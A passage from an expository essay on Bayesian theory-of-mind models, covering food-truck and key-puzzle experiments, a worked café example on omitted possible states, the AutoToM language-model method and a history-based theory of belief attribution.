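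The observer first lists the possible worlds, which here are the ways of assigning trucks to spaces. A candidate belief gives each world a probability, and a candidate desire gives each truck a utility. For each pair of a belief and a desire, the observer works out how likely the student would be to act as he did. The observer assumes that the student notices whatever is in his line of sight and rules out worlds that don't match it. The observer also assumes that the student tends to choose the action with the highest expected utility, including a small penalty for every step, but sometimes chooses a worse one.

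Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each pair after the observer has seen the actions:

$$P(b, d \mid a) = \frac{P(a \mid b, d)\, P(b, d)}{\sum_{b', d'} P(a \mid b', d')\, P(b', d')}.$$

Here $b$ is the student's initial belief, $d$ is his desire, $a$ is what he did, and $P(b, d)$ is the probability the observer gave the pair beforehand.

Most pairs of preference and belief explain the student's walk badly. If he liked Korean food best, he would have stopped at the first truck. If he liked Lebanese food best, he would have stayed at the second. If he liked Mexican food best but was sure that the truck wasn't there, he would have had no reason to walk round the building. The best explanation is that he likes Mexican food best and thought the truck was probably in the far space. The 16 people who judged this scene drew the same conclusion, although the Mexican truck never appears in it.

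In two experiments with many scenes of this kind, the calculation closely matched people's judgments. Baker and colleagues compared it with three simpler methods, one of which assumes that the agent already knows the true state of the world. Young children make this mistake about Maxi. The assumption can't explain the student's walk, because a student who knew where both trucks were would not have walked round the building and back, whatever he liked to eat.

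The observer can also use the calculation to learn about the world. If the observer can't see the far space, and the student walks round the building and doesn't return, there is probably a truck there that the student likes better than the Korean one.

### Keys in boxes

Later experiments used a puzzle in which a player has to reach one of four gems. Some gems are behind locked doors, and the keys may be inside closed boxes. In *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024), 100 people watched animations of the player and rated statements such as "The player believes that there is a red key in box 1." The player always knew what was in the boxes, but the participants didn't. If the player needed a blue key and walked past box 1, for instance, the participants concluded that the player didn't believe there was a blue key in it.

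The program listed every combination of a goal and an arrangement of keys, and calculated how well each explained the player's moves. Its answers correlated with people's judgments at 0.93 for goals and 0.92 for beliefs, where 1 would be a perfect linear match.

The second figure depends on how the program weights the possible worlds. If it starts by treating every arrangement of keys as equally likely, the correlation falls to 0.86. "There is a red key in box 1 or box 2" is true in more arrangements than "there is a red key in box 1", so it starts with a higher probability. People didn't seem to treat it as more likely at the start, and the program matched them better when every statement started with a probability of one half.

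In *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind*, Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues let the player be ignorant or mistaken about the boxes. One group of participants wrote sentences about the player's beliefs, and about 200 others rated a selection of these sentences. The table shows how well three versions of the program matched the ratings.

| What the program assumes about the player | Correlation with people's ratings |
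|---|---|
| May be wrong about the boxes, and plans ahead | 0.76 |
| May be wrong about the boxes, but only moves towards the goal | 0.40 |
| Knows what is in every box | 0.10 |

The last version is the program from the 2024 experiment. It had matched people's judgments almost perfectly when the player knew where the keys were, but it barely matched them when the player might not know. The two experiments used different scenes and statements, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but that probably doesn't explain such a large drop.

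One scene shows how hard it can be to tell whether an agent has ruled out a state. When the player walks away from box 3, people think it fairly likely that the player believes the box is empty. The player then finds box 2 empty and turns back towards box 3. People become less confident that the player initially believed box 3 was empty, but they don't abandon the idea. The player may have been sure it was empty and then changed its mind, or may only have thought box 2 was more promising.

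Ying and colleagues also estimated what people mean by such statements. The program fitted the ratings best when "believes" required a probability of at least 0.75, "must" at least 0.95 and "might" at least 0.2. By these thresholds, a player who gives box 3 a probability of 0.1 of containing the key doesn't think the key "might" be there. But that probability could still affect where the player goes, so an ordinary description of what someone thinks possible may leave out part of the belief set.

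People also leave out beliefs that don't explain what the agent is doing. In *Belief Attribution as Mental Explanation* (Ying, Hillel and colleagues, 2025), 41 participants ranked three plausible statements about the player's beliefs by how likely they would be to use each one. If the player walks to box 1, it seems more natural to say that the player thinks the key is there than that the player thinks box 2 is empty, even if the player has just looked inside box 2. People's rankings correlated at 0.81 with a measure of how far a belief had caused the player's actions, but only at 0.36 with the probability that the statement was true. Someone who relied on such descriptions would learn which beliefs had affected the player's actions, but not everything the player had ruled out.

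All these correlations measure agreement with other people. The player is an animated figure whose moves the experimenters designed, so nobody can check the ratings against what it believed. If most participants shared a mistake like the omniscience error, a program that made the same mistake would score higher for it.

The experimenters also fix the possible states in advance. In the food-truck scene, participants could say that the student had expected the Lebanese truck, the Mexican truck or an empty space, but not a fourth truck. In the key puzzles, every missing key is in one of two or three boxes. These experiments therefore test how people and programs weigh the states they are given, not whether they would have thought of the right states themselves.

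Longer lists also make the calculation much harder. The 2025 program builds each candidate belief by distributing three equal weights among the possible states. With $n$ states, this gives

$$\binom{n+2}{3}$$

candidate beliefs, which is 220 for 10 states and 171,700 for 100. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't easily extend to large sets of beliefs. The three weights also mean that no candidate belief can include more than three states. The program therefore has no exact way to describe a player who thinks the keys could be arranged in any of ten ways.

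### A café that may be closed

Suppose an observer sees a man walk past a café at eight o'clock on a Sunday morning. Before this, the observer thought there was an 80 per cent chance that the man liked coffee. If the man likes coffee and thinks the café is open, there is a 10 per cent chance that he will walk past. If he dislikes coffee or thinks the café is closed, the chance is 90 per cent.

One observer considers only states in which the café is open, so in every belief on this observer's list the man thinks it is open. A second observer also considers states in which the café is closed, and assigns a probability of one half to the man thinking it is closed, whatever his tastes. The table shows the results of applying Bayes' rule to both lists.

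| The man | Chance of walking past | First observer: before | First observer: after | Second observer: before | Second observer: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes coffee, thinks it is open | 0.1 | 80% | 30.8% | 40% | 6.9% |
| Likes coffee, thinks it is closed | 0.9 | not on the list | not on the list | 40% | 62.1% |
| Dislikes coffee, thinks it is open | 0.9 | 20% | 69.2% | 10% | 15.5% |
| Dislikes coffee, thinks it is closed | 0.9 | not on the list | not on the list | 10% | 15.5% |

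The first observer concludes that the man probably dislikes coffee. The second thinks it much more likely that he likes coffee and believes the café is closed. Both saw the same walk and started with the same assumptions about his tastes and how he chooses. The first observer also attributed to him a belief he may not have, that the café is open, without considering that he might believe it is closed.

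More evidence of the same kind makes the first observer's mistake worse. If the man walks past on four more Sundays, and his tastes and beliefs stay the same, the first observer becomes more than 99.99 per cent certain that he dislikes coffee. The second still assigns a probability of about two thirds to his liking coffee and thinking the café is closed, and about one third to his disliking coffee. Watching him on more Sundays won't help the second observer decide, because a belief and a utility can explain the same choice equally well.

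Now suppose the man passes on Monday afternoon, sees people drinking coffee inside, and goes in. If the chance of this is 0.9 for someone who likes coffee and 0.1 for someone who doesn't, the second observer becomes 95 per cent certain that he likes coffee. The first observer is still 99.9 per cent certain that he doesn't, and has to treat the visit as a fluke.

An observer sitting inside the café on Sunday is especially likely to leave out "closed", because they can see that the café isn't closed. But the man outside may not know this, just as Maxi doesn't know that his mother has moved the chocolate. As in the three-card game, the observer has to list every state the agent may still consider possible.

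A longer list isn't always better. The man might also think that the queue is too long, that the café takes only cash, or that his former boss is inside. The more of these beliefs the observer considers likely, the less he can learn about the man's tastes from seeing him walk past. If the observer were sure that a coffee drinker would have one of these reasons to stay out, he would consider the man equally likely to walk past whether or not he likes coffee, and his estimate of the chance that the man likes coffee would stay at 80 per cent.

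### Letting a program propose the possibilities

In these experiments, the researchers wrote the lists themselves. *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) instead has a language model suggest which beliefs, goals and observations to consider. The program reads a story and a question about someone's state of mind, then picks out what happened and in what order. The language model proposes a few possibilities for whatever the story leaves unstated, and estimates the probabilities used in Bayes' rule. The program discards the least plausible possibilities and calculates an answer.

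If the answer is too uncertain, the program changes its model of the person. It can add another kind of mental state, such as a goal, or take earlier events into account. It scores each version of the model by

$$U = -H - \alpha m,$$

where $H$ is the uncertainty (entropy) of the answer, $m$ is the number of unobserved mental variables in the model, and $\alpha$ is the cost of each one. A model therefore scores well if it is simple and gives a confident answer.

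In one story, a florist called Kavya sees some fresh roses, and a monkey then damages them without her knowledge. She starts to arrange them in a bouquet for a customer. The program's first model of her belief about the roses leaves out this action, and gives "fresh" and "damaged" a probability of one half each. The program then adds her action and her goal of making a beautiful bouquet. Someone with that goal would be unlikely to use roses she knew were damaged, so her action is evidence that she believes they are fresh.

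Zhang and colleagues tested the program on five sets of questions. With GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, it answered 80.9 per cent correctly on average, compared with 63.4 per cent for GPT-4o on its own. When people specified the models by hand instead of letting the program choose them, the average was 82.7 per cent. The program raised GPT-4o's score from 82.4 to 86.9 per cent on one set of short stories, and from 44.0 to 75.5 per cent on a set that combined video with long texts. Language models have improved since then, so these figures don't show how much the method would help a current one.

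AutoToM proposes the possible states itself, but it bases them on the question, which helps it a great deal. Kavya's question, for example, already mentions both fresh and damaged roses. Asking whether the man outside the café thinks it is closed would likewise supply the missing state. If the question asked only whether he likes coffee, the language model would have to introduce opening hours itself. Zhang and colleagues report that the program sometimes proposes irrelevant possibilities and sometimes fails to identify a relevant mental state.

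Scoring models by their confidence can also favour a list that leads to the wrong conclusion. After five Sundays, the list without "closed" gives an almost certain answer about the man's tastes, while the list with "closed" leaves the odds at two to one, so the scoring rule would choose the list without "closed". A program that looks for more explanations only when it is uncertain would not look for one here.

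### Reconstructing what the agent has seen and heard

An observer can also find the agent's belief set by working out what information the agent has received. In *The Theory of Mind Utility*, Gurney and Marsella (2026) propose reconstructing what a person has encountered, in what order, from whom, and how far the person trusts each source. They object that Bayesian theories of mind generally take beliefs as given. Baker and colleagues update the student's beliefs when he sees a truck, but they start from a preset range of initial beliefs and don't explain how he acquired them.

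In Gurney and Marsella's main example, a bag of popcorn is labeled "chocolate", and Sam can't see inside. What she believes depends on her history.

| What Sam has encountered | What she believes is in the bag |
|---|---|
| Nothing to do with the bag | No belief |
| The label | Chocolate |
| A trusted friend, who told her that it holds popcorn and to ignore the label; then the label | Popcorn |

In the first row, Sam is like the oil trader who has never thought of a negative price. Sam has no belief about the contents, so an observer who has to choose between "chocolate" and "popcorn" can't describe her correctly.

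A history would also help to prevent omniscience errors. Taylor's history contains the rule about the globe and the password, but not the globe itself, so she has no basis for concluding that the password is "pear". Gurney and Marsella predict that mistakes about a person's history will lead to corresponding mistakes about their beliefs. An observer who wrongly thinks that Taylor has been in the library will overestimate what she knows. Someone who doesn't know that a friend told Sam about the popcorn will underestimate what Sam knows.

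To choose between beliefs, the observer in their theory considers one candidate at a time and gives it a score between 0 and 1 for how well it fits the person's history and behaviour. The observer's confidence after $\ell$ candidates must never fall and must be at least as high as the best score so far. One formula that meets these conditions is

$$C_\ell = 1 - \prod_{j=1}^{\ell} (1 - f_j),$$

where $f_j$ is the score of candidate $j$. The observer stops when confidence is high enough and accepts the candidate with the best score. If confidence is still too low after a limited number of candidates, the observer rejects them all and relies less in future on the assumptions behind them.

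High confidence doesn't mean the observer has found the right belief. If two candidates both score 0.7, the formula gives $1 - 0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.91$, which is above the threshold of 0.9 that Gurney and Marsella use in their simulation. The observer would stop, even though nothing favours one candidate over the other. Gurney and Marsella accept this and take high confidence to mean only that the person's behaviour makes sense. The same could happen with the man outside the café, because disliking coffee and thinking the café is closed both fit his behaviour well.

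*How to Determine Which Possible Worlds an Agent Takes into Account* does not test its theory on people. Its simulation checks that the theory's parts work together and reproduce the example. When the model included both the friend's trustworthiness and the advice to ignore the label, the program's output was that Sam believed the bag held popcorn. With both removed, the output was chocolate. Removing only one still gave popcorn, so the example doesn't show that an observer needs both kinds of information. The simulation also ignores the order in which Sam receives information, although that order is central to the theory.

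The theory does not specify how an observer comes up with candidates or scores them. It also takes the reconstructed history as given, even though the observer may have got it wrong. In the café example, the observer would need to know whether the man outside had read the opening hours on the door or heard about them from a colleague. An observer who had never considered that the café might be closed would have no reason to ask.
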